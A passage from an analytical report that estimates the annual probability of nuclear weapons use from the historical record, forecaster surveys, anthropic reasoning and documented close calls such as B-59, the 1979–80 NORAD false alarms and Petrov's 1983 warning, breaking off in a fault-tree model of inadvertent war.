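The same formula shows how surprising the record would be at other levels of risk.

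| Annual probability of use | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent |
| 3 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 7 percent | 0.3 percent |

The record is strong evidence against a constant annual risk of 7 percent and fairly good evidence against 3 percent, but it provides very little evidence about lower figures. Eighty years without wartime use is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent a year as at 1 percent, although the first rate means an average of one use in a thousand years and the second means one in a century. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* likewise concludes that history is still consistent with one nuclear war every hundred years.

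Even a short period without an attack can refute a forecast that puts the risk high enough. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) lists the physicist Richard Garwin's 2007 estimate of a 20 percent chance per year of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the 19 years since then would have been only about 1.4 percent.

### Whether 1945 belongs in the count

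Counting 1945 as a year with wartime use doubles the estimate from the rule of succession, to 2.4 percent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that the 1945 case has little relevance today, partly because Japan didn't know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have made it surrender by threatening to use one. Japan also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

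The argument for including 1945 is that it is the only evidence of what a government does when it has the bomb, is fighting a total war and expects no nuclear reply. The United States used the weapon three weeks after the Trinity test. Conditions were unusual, but they will probably be unusual next time too, so it is hard to defend leaving the only positive case out of a forecast of any use in war. But 1945 can't count as a war between two nuclear-armed states, so a forecast of that should start with the first Soviet test in August 1949. The rule of succession then gives 1/79, or 1.3 percent. Removing the four years of American monopoly barely changes the estimate.

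Forecasters had the same argument in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict various catastrophes and try to change each other's minds. For one question, they estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Most of those who discussed a base rate put it at zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far fewer people than that. Others counted hostile uses of any size and got one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event. A third group did the same but excluded the Second World War as an outlier, and got zero. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

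Much of this dispute is about which kind of event the base rate should measure. Hiroshima is a poor guide to the frequency of wars that kill a tenth of humanity, but a reasonable one to the frequency of attacks that kill thousands. The forecasters who started from a base rate of zero also had no agreed way to turn it into a forecast. Some applied the rule of three, and others didn't describe a method.

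| Outcome | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4 percent | 4.5 percent |
| More than 10 percent of humanity killed by 2030 | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| More than 10 percent of humanity killed by 2100 | 4 percent | 8 percent |

The median forecasts for an attack that kills more than 1,000 people work out to about half a percent a year, close to the Jeffreys estimate. But only four nuclear experts answered that question, so their agreement with the superforecasters means little. The two groups' track records don't help much in choosing between them either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, across all topics, that had resolved by mid-2025.

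### Why today's risk may differ from the average

All of these formulas assume that the risk is the same every year, which is almost certainly false. *How to Select Observers* (2020), a paper on reasoning from one's own existence, assumes that the early nuclear years were more dangerous than later ones. If so, today's risk is below the average. But the record is also compatible with a rising risk. If the risk had been 0.5 percent a year until 2021 and 10 percent a year since, the chance of 81 years without wartime use would be 40 percent, compared with 44 percent for a steady risk of 1 percent a year. The upper bound of 3.6 percent applies to the average over the whole period, so the present risk could be well above it.

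Forecasters thought the risk had jumped in the autumn of 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects their estimates from those weeks. In late October the prediction market Polymarket gave a 6 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon within two months, and another market, Hypermind, gave 11 percent for a hostile detonation by anyone. The rule of succession would have given about 0.2 percent for any two months, so these forecasts were roughly 30 and 50 times higher. Two groups of skilled forecasters also estimated the chance of a Russian detonation in Ukraine within a year. Samotsvety put it at 16 percent and Good Judgment at 5 percent. None of these events happened, but that was the likely outcome even if the forecasts of 5 to 16 percent were right.

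The formulas also treat each year as an independent trial. But the same leaders, war plans and disputes carry over from one year to the next, so 81 years contain fewer than 81 independent trials. For example, ten years without nuclear use under one cautious leader are mostly evidence of that leader's caution.

Counting decades instead of years barely changes the estimate, since eight decades without nuclear use give 1/10 per decade, or about 1 percent a year. But crises may be a better unit of exposure than calendar time. Steward thinks nuclear war was a credible prospect in only three, over Cuba in 1962, in the Middle East in 1973 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. Three crises without nuclear use give an estimate of 1/5 per crisis, with a 95 percent upper bound of 63 percent. At 20 percent each, three crises in 81 years average about 0.7 percent a year, which is close to the other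 estimates, but the next crisis of that kind would be very dangerous.

Other units imply opposite trends in the risk. The world has about a sixth as many warheads as in 1986, so if the risk depends on the number of warheads, it is now well below its peak. If it depends on the number of pairs of nuclear states that could fight each other, it has risen, because two states make one pair and nine make 36. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but India and Pakistan do, and they were not a nuclear pair for most of the Cold War.

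### Why each quiet year lowers the estimate

In these models, a year without wartime use lowers the estimated risk because it gives the forecaster some evidence about the true rate, but it doesn't change that rate. A forecaster in 1945 might have thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1 or 3 percent, which gives an expected risk of 1.55 percent. The lower rate had a 92 percent chance of producing 81 years without use, while the higher rate had only an 8 percent chance. After those 81 years, the probability of the higher rate therefore falls from 50 to about 8 percent, and the expected risk falls to 0.34 percent.

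How far the estimate should fall depends on how unsure the forecaster was at the start. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts in 1962 with a guess of 1 percent a year. This multiplies a 4 percent annual chance of a crisis as severe as the Cuban one by a 25 percent chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war. If the forecaster was nearly certain of that figure, 62 years without nuclear war lower it only to 0.986 percent. If the forecaster thought the risk could be anywhere from nothing to several percent, the same years lower it to 0.637 percent. Dynomight thinks the politics that might lead to nuclear war are far too complicated for anyone to be sure of the original figure, and so favours a modest reduction.

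The same learning affects long-range forecasts. Compounding a fixed risk of 1/83 a year gives a 70 percent chance of nuclear use over the next century. The rule of succession gives 55 percent, because further decades without use would be evidence that the annual risk had been lower all along. The rule gives 19 percent for the period up to August 2045, and the Jeffreys prior gives 10 percent.

Experts give lower figures, but for a much worse event. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A 1997 survey is closer to the question of any use in war. The median nuclear expert in it gave a 29 percent chance of use in combat by 2047, which Williams and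 colleagues convert to about 0.7 percent a year. In 1997, both formulas would have given higher figures, about 1.9 and 0.9 percent a year.

Quiet years are evidence about future risk only while conditions stay roughly the same. If conditions in the two-rate example changed so much that the old record became irrelevant, both rates would be equally likely again and the expected risk would return to 1.55 percent. A smaller change would undo part of the reduction. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If the risk of any nuclear use rose in the same proportions, tripling it would return the rule-of-succession estimate to its level in about 1971, and doubling it would return the estimate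 to its level in about 1985.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Some writers argue that a quiet history says little or nothing about the risk, because people could not have observed the alternative. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. Applied to nuclear war, the argument runs as follows:

1. A large enough nuclear war would have left nobody to study the record.
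2. Anyone who studies the record will therefore find that no such war has happened, however high the risk was.
3. An observation that people would make at any level of risk can't tell them what the risk is.
4. So the absence of such a war is no evidence that the risk was low.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom quantify the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a one in two chance of happening in some period, and that humanity survives such an eruption one time in ten. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption and five survive one. Only five of the 55 surviving planets have had an eruption, so survivors would estimate the chance at 1 in 11, which is 5.5 times too low. The bias grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. The paper therefore concludes that nobody should trust historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone.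 Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier made the same objection, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, to inferring that cosmic disasters are rare because life on Earth has lasted four billion years.

The argument hardly applies to nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of observers. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which a nuclear war kills everyone. In the tournament, the median estimates for extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100 were 0.074 percent among superforecasters and 0.55 percent among nuclear experts, a small fraction of their estimates for a nuclear catastrophe. If humanity would survive 95 percent of nuclear wars, the formula used by Ćirković and colleagues gives a bias of a factor of about 1.03 instead of 5.5. A single weapon used on a battlefield would cause no bias. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards.

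The third premise is also doubtful, even for wars that nobody would survive. Dynomight compares two games with revolvers. In one, each gun is either fully loaded or empty, so a player who pulls the trigger once and lives knows that the gun is empty. In the other, every gun has bullets in half its chambers, and the player learns nothing about the next pull by surviving. A player learns from surviving only if they were unsure how the gun was loaded. The threat of death makes no difference, since a player who aimed at the ground would learn as much.

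*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) reaches the same conclusion with a more careful argument. Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth from a planet with no dangerous volcanoes. Jill could have found Earth dead, so she can learn something from finding it alive. Jack lives on Earth and has the same facts about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for his estimate to differ from hers. He argues that the 5.5 figure leaves out half of the evidence. Among planets that have survived, a low rate of past eruptions does suggest a higher true rate. But surviving for many generations is already strong evidence that the true rate is low. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

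An undergraduate philosophy paper, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, revives the argument in a form that doesn't require the war to cause extinction. It supposes that many parallel worlds exist and that a global nuclear war kills 95 percent of a world's people. If half the worlds have had such a war, about 95 percent of living people are in the other half, so nobody should be surprised to live in a world that hasn't had one.

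Specialists in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence, disagree about whether this weakens the evidence. Suppose that such wars have struck either 95 percent of worlds or only 5 percent. Some specialists reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone alive. About half of living people would have a quiet past in the dangerous case and nearly all would in the safe one, so a quiet past favours the safe case by about two to one. Others accept the self-indication assumption, which gives extra weight to hypotheses under which more people exist. They get 19 to one, the same ratio as a statistician who ignored the issue. A quiet past is evidence of low risk on either view.

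Specialists also disagree about the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to infer that humanity probably won't last for vastly more generations. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends it and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2 percent. *How to Select Observers* finds no such effect, because the world's present age only sets a minimum for how long it will last. A forecaster of nuclear use doesn't need to settle this, since 0.2 percent is lower than both simple estimates.

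### Deterrence, taboo or luck

A forecast depends on why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even though the arithmetic doesn't. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Steward finds some support for it in the history of wars. States with nuclear weapons make up less than 4 percent of states but have taken part in about 20 percent of wars since 1946. Yet the only war they have fought against each other is the small Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999.

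Statistical tests of this pattern are much less convincing. Steward reviews one that found pairs of non-nuclear states to be at least 893,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs of nuclear states, a result he doesn't believe. A more careful study by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found non-nuclear pairs 1.6 times as likely to go to war, with a range from about 0.09 to 30, too wide to establish even the direction of the effect. When they counted Kargil as a war, the estimate fell to about 0.5.

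A long peace between major powers might have happened without nuclear weapons. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated the years from 1823 to 2003 with a constant rate of war, and 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) suggests waiting three times the average interval between wars before concluding that wars have become rarer. For wars on the scale of the two world wars, it puts the wait at 300 years.

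If deterrence explains the record, the risk should stay low as long as leaders are rational, well informed and sure that the other side can hit back. Deterrence gives little protection against a false alarm or a leader who expects to lose power anyway. It also doesn't explain some of the restraint. Steward notes that Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina have all attacked nuclear-armed states or their territories. None of the four had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet the states they attacked didn't use theirs.

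A taboo on use explains these cases better. On this account, leaders have come to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate and not just risky, and each decade without use makes the first use harder to justify. The actual risk would then fall over time, whereas in the simple models only the estimate falls. But a taboo could fail all at once, so the years after a first use might be far more dangerous than any before it. Scouras points out that nobody has done the research to show this, and that a limited nuclear strike might even strengthen the taboo. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops on how a crisis might escalate generally doubted that concern for the taboo would much affect an American response once an adversary had used a nuclear weapon. They were not judging how well the taboo prevents a first use.

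The third explanation is luck. General Lee Butler, who once commanded American nuclear forces, credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to "some combination of skill, luck, and divine intervention", and suspected that the last contributed most. A forecaster can plausibly assume only so much luck. If the risk had been a steady 7 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without wartime use would have been about 1 in 350. It is much more plausible that the world was lucky in one or two crises. President Kennedy thought that the chance of the Soviet Union going to war over Cuba had been between one in three and even, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than 1 in 100. If the chance was even, and the risk in each of the other 80 years was 0.5 percent, the world had a one in three chance of getting through all 81. In that case an ordinary year is fairly safe, and the forecast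 depends mainly on how often such crises occur and how close each one comes to war.

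## What counts as a nuclear close call and how many there were

Published lists of nuclear close calls contain from 10 to 60 entries. Their compilers mostly agree about which incidents happened, but disagree about how close to nuclear use an incident must come to count and whether some of the best-known cases came close at all.

### Four kinds of close call

A nuclear close call is an incident that came close to causing nuclear use. The definition needs some idea of closeness because almost any incident could have led to nuclear use with enough further bad luck. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute working paper, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) suppose that anyone able to launch a nuclear weapon has some inclination to do so, and will launch only if that inclination crosses a threshold. A war or a false alarm raises the inclination, and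 a strong taboo raises the threshold. A close call is an event that brings the two close together. Nobody can measure either one, so judgements of closeness depend on what the people involved did and what they later said about it.

There are four main kinds:

- In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders consider using the weapons on purpose, or events escalate in ways that neither side wants.
- In a false warning, sensors, computers or operators report an attack that isn't happening, and the danger is that the supposed victim retaliates.
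- In a loss of control over launch, the people entitled to decide no longer control the weapons. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase stopped working, and control may have passed to the chief of the general staff.
- In a misread exercise, one side mistakes the other's training for preparations to attack.

Weapon accidents that carry no risk of war belong in a separate category. If a bomber crashes with a bomb aboard, whether the bomb scatters radioactive material or even explodes depends on its design, not on what anyone believes about an enemy. Weapon-years are also a better unit of exposure for such accidents than crises are. The two categories overlap when an accident could look like an attack, as when a nuclear-armed bomber crashed near an American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in 1968.

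### A submarine near Cuba

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and could not tell whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but he surfaced after consulting two other officers.

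In the best-known version, one of those officers, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed a launch that the other two wanted. But the submarine's communications officer later said that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo deliberately, though it might have gone off by accident, and that Arkhipov helped calm the captain. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that all four Soviet submarines on the mission had permission to launch without orders, while Baum and colleagues treat the question as open.

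The submarine's communication with Moscow failed, and the Americans did not know what the submarine carried. The captain's consultation with his officers was the safeguard that worked. If the first version is right, one man's presence may have prevented a nuclear attack, but the evidence for both versions comes largely from the memories of people who were there.

### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

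On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow got into the live system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The satellites and radars, which were still working, showed no launches.

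The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a famous story from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. In the story, an aide wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and reports 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rings again to say that other warning systems have detected nothing. Gates heard the story second-hand, and its details may fit the June 1980 alarm better than this one in November 1979.

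At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared and then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, while the Pentagon's command post received a different set of warnings. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts had caused the false warnings. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the fault.

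*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, found that all the command posts had recognised the June warnings as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts did not fit a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different counts. The design of the test message had failed, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. But the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to each command post, so officers could check the warnings independently. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

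Their report also shows how much a count depends on the threshold for a close call. American officers had three levels of conference about possible attacks, and only the third would have included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
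| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Over those 18 months, the number of false warnings could be 147, four or none, depending on what counts as one. Even the four were not equally serious. On 3 June, for example, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident, after everyone had decided the data were wrong.

### Three Soviet and Russian alarms

On 25 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The columnist Ross Douthat recounts that Petrov relied on intuition and on the assumption that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. His judgement was correct, but a fault that showed hundreds of missiles, like the American one four years earlier, would have removed his main reason for doubt.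 Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had already warned an American envoy that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" of war through miscalculation. During the exercise, Soviet forces put nuclear bombers on runway alert and moved leaders to a bunker.

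How frightened Soviet leaders were during the 1983 exercise is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that they saw no real danger of imminent conflict. But in 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Documents released by the National Security Archive (2013) suggest that some Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and others did not. Neither side understood how the other saw the exercise. The danger passed when the exercise ended, and no formal safeguard clearly stopped it.

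The last of the three came on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway and operators took it for a possible missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Continued tracking served as the safeguard by showing that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons, although elsewhere in the paper they decline to judge how close any incident came. The calm political setting probably helped. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) studies this case alongside Petrov's and Able Archer, partly to compare how the security environment affects such decisions.

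### Why the lists range from 10 to 60

Baum and colleagues' dataset has 60 incidents. One is the Second World War, in which the United States used nuclear weapons, so the other 59 are possible close calls.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Wars and crises, including the Second World War | 34 |
| False alarms, including misread exercises | 15 |
| Loss of control, or outsiders seeking a bomb or its materials | 8 |
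| Accidents with weapons | 3 |

Some incidents in the dataset were never close to nuclear use. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought an Australian ranch hoping to mine uranium, and the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Another entry is a foiled uranium theft in Ukraine in 2015. Baum and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded at least 714 thefts or losses of nuclear material, so including every such case would make the dataset more than ten times as long.

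*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, lists only 13 incidents, from 1962 to 2002. It covers cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, and excludes weapon accidents. It also excludes the Berlin crisis of 1961, because Lewis and colleagues thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven it. Baum and colleagues report that President Kennedy considered a first strike during that crisis, and that officials drew up a plan to hit 1,077 targets. A list limited to misjudgements can therefore leave out a crisis in which a president deliberately considered nuclear war.

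Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, counts ten accidental incidents that had some real chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. By contrast, Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents to argue that hardly any came close.

| List | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 60 | Wars, crises, false alarms, accidents and terrorism |
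| Tertrais | 49 | Alleged crises and technical incidents |
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 | Near use through misjudgement |
| Lewis and Aghlani | 12 | Well-known cases, briefly told |
| Wildeford | 10 | Accidental incidents only |

Baum and colleagues' dataset contains 49 incidents if you exclude the Second World War, weapon accidents, and cases involving terrorists or smugglers. Tertrais lists the same number, though the individual cases may differ. Evidently, someone can compile a long list of incidents without thinking the world was often in danger.

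Compilers also divide events differently. Baum and colleagues list at least five events for October 1962: the Cuban crisis itself, the B-59 incident and three false alarms or mistaken orders. Lewis and colleagues list three. The incidents during the crisis would probably have been less dangerous without it, so counting them separately gives a single month a great deal of weight.

### Working procedures or luck

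Tertrais concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to war. His later book, reviewed in Nonfiction's *The Past and Future of Nuclear Deterrence*, lists 18 moments when nuclear weapons could have been used. He doubts that the world was close to nuclear war in any of them, because leaders either never really considered using the weapons or deliberately decided against it.

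The June 1980 alarm is good evidence for his view. The warning system had two independent ways of detecting missiles so that officers could check one against the other, and they did. The engineers then fixed the fault. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers.

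Pelopidas, a co-author of *Too Close for Comfort*, takes the opposite view in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, arguing that governments and scholars are overconfident that they can control nuclear crises and have failed to learn from past ones. Lewis and colleagues add that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Because these outcomes depended on someone breaking the rules, they are weak evidence of how the next person will behave.

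The Florida satellite incident of 28 October 1962 fits this view. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit Florida shortly after 9 a.m. They discovered their mistake only when nothing exploded. A satellite had appeared while they were running a test tape. The facility that should have warned them about the satellite had been given other work because of the crisis, even though the crisis made such warnings more necessary. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating.

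Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a related objection to the reassuring account of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same false warnings could have been much more dangerous during a serious confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the command system was badly designed.

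Tertrais is more convincing than Pelopidas about peacetime false warnings, because several independent checks usually had to fail before anyone could launch. Pelopidas has the stronger case about crises, when communications break down and people expect an attack. Tertrais's test, unlike Pelopidas's, is whether a leader considered using nuclear weapons. That test misses the danger on B-59, which came from a submarine captain whom no leader could reach.

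### What the record leaves out

The United States has released far more about its nuclear incidents than other countries have about theirs. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the incidents involving the United States than of others, and six of Wildeford's ten incidents are mainly American. Lewis and colleagues found little about China or North Korea, but they warn against treating this lack of information as a sign of safety and suggest that the known cases may be only a small part of the total. *France* (Pelopidas 2019), a study of how the country commands its nuclear forces, describes French accidents and close calls, but none of them is among the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort*.

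Disclosure can take decades even in the United States. The press reported the November 1979 alarm within days, but another false alert, on 28 May 1980, did not become public until 2012. The 1990 report on Able Archer came out in 2015 after a 12-year effort to obtain it. That year a former missile operator described an order to launch 32 missiles from Okinawa during the Cuban crisis, 53 years earlier, though others dispute his account. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) gave new details of a false warning of a submarine-launched missile in October 1979, which Hart and Goldwater had mentioned in a single sentence.

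Some incidents cannot be disclosed because no one recorded them. Hart and Goldwater found that, before June 1980, NORAD had kept no records of false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that such errors happened two or three times a year.

These delays make recent decades look safer than they were. If many incidents take 30 or 40 years to become public, historians can't yet compare the 2010s fairly with the 1960s. A falling count of known incidents is therefore weak evidence for Wildeford's claim that accidental nuclear war has become less likely. The claim may still be right, since the end of the Cold War and better equipment are good reasons to expect fewer dangerous alarms.

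### Crises since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the most serious nuclear crisis in decades. President Putin warned countries that might interfere of consequences "you have never seen in history". *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), an essay on theories of nuclear deterrence, opens with this threat. Forecasters' estimates of the risk rose sharply that autumn, but there is no public evidence that Russia prepared to fire a nuclear weapon.

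On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. This was a loss of control over launch, although no nuclear weapon was involved. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Theatrum Belli's *Livre : Pax atomica ?*, a French review of Tertrais's book, mentions this clash alongside Russian threats, North Korean missile programmes and American and Israeli operations in Iran as reminders of nuclear danger since 2022.

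Baum and colleagues would probably count both the war in Ukraine and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, since their dataset already includes the Kargil War and Russia's threats over Ukraine from 2013 to 2015. Lewis and colleagues count only cases with evidence that misjudgement nearly led to nuclear use, and nobody has published such evidence for either conflict. Any false warnings that Russian, Indian or Pakistani officers received during these conflicts would probably still be secret.

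## From close calls to an annual probability of nuclear war

The record of non-use doesn't show whether leaders were never tempted to use nuclear weapons or nearly used them a dozen times. Close calls add this information by showing how far events went before they stopped. To estimate the probability of nuclear war from close calls, analysts treat war as the end of a chain of events. They estimate how often the first event happens, then multiply that rate by the chance that each later barrier fails.

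Engineers use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, on reactors and spacecraft. Martin Hellman, a retired Stanford engineer, illustrates it in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* with the loss of a Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in July 2000. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. No Concorde had crashed before, so a count of crashes would have put the risk at zero. But Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chances of a fire and a crash, and seen the danger in advance.

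The probability that each barrier in the chain fails has to be conditional on everything before it having gone wrong. For example, leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, so an analyst who estimated this probability from their behaviour in calm times would get too low a figure.

### Hellman's calculation

In 2008 Hellman published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. To keep it manageable he considered only crises over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, takes students through the four steps:

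1. An event occurs that could start a crisis over Cuba. Hellman counts three in the 50 years from 1960: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three in 50 years is 6 percent a year.
2. The event leads to a major crisis. One of the three did, so the chance is 1/3, and a major crisis happens at a rate of 2 percent a year.
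3. The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. Hellman puts this at 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.2 to 1 percent a year.
4. Nuclear use leads to full-scale war. He again assumes 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

The estimated annual probability of nuclear use therefore ranges from 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.002 to 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.01.

The number of starting events doesn't affect the combined result of the first two steps, because it cancels out. If historians found ten such events instead of three, their rate would rise to 20 percent a year and the share that led to a crisis would fall to one in ten, but the product would still be 2 percent. That figure depends only on there having been one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. Hellman has since merged the two steps, on the grounds that fewer estimates leave less room for error and unconscious bias. Extending the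 count to 2026 lowers the rate of crises to about 1.5 percent a year.

The range of 10 to 50 percent comes from what participants in the 1962 crisis said about it. Kennedy's estimate, between one in three and even, sets the top of the range. Bundy's estimate was about 1 percent, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounts both men because neither knew at the time that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. This is a good reason to think Bundy's estimate was too low, but it doesn't show by how much. Replacing 10 percent with Bundy's 1 percent would reduce the low end of the annual estimate from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent.

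Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis unrelated to Cuba, but it is a lower bound only if the inputs are right. Cuba was also the site of the worst crisis on record, so its history probably overstates how often a trouble spot picked in advance would produce a similar one.

### A fault tree for false alarms

A more elaborate model covers inadvertent war, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates this risk for the United States and Russia with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and when several things must go wrong together, multiplies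 the rate of the starting event by the chance of each further failure.

Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If there are x alarms a year on average, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). If a fraction p of alarms gets past a barrier, the ones that do also follow a Poisson process, with rate px, so the whole tree reduces to a single annual rate.

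| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 percent | Hellman's counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Lower-level false alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Serious false alarms | None or two a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a serious alarm reaches the leader | A wide range | No known American case |
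| Chance that the leader then launches | A wide range | No known launch |
| Nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other state | A wide range | 2005 survey of security experts |

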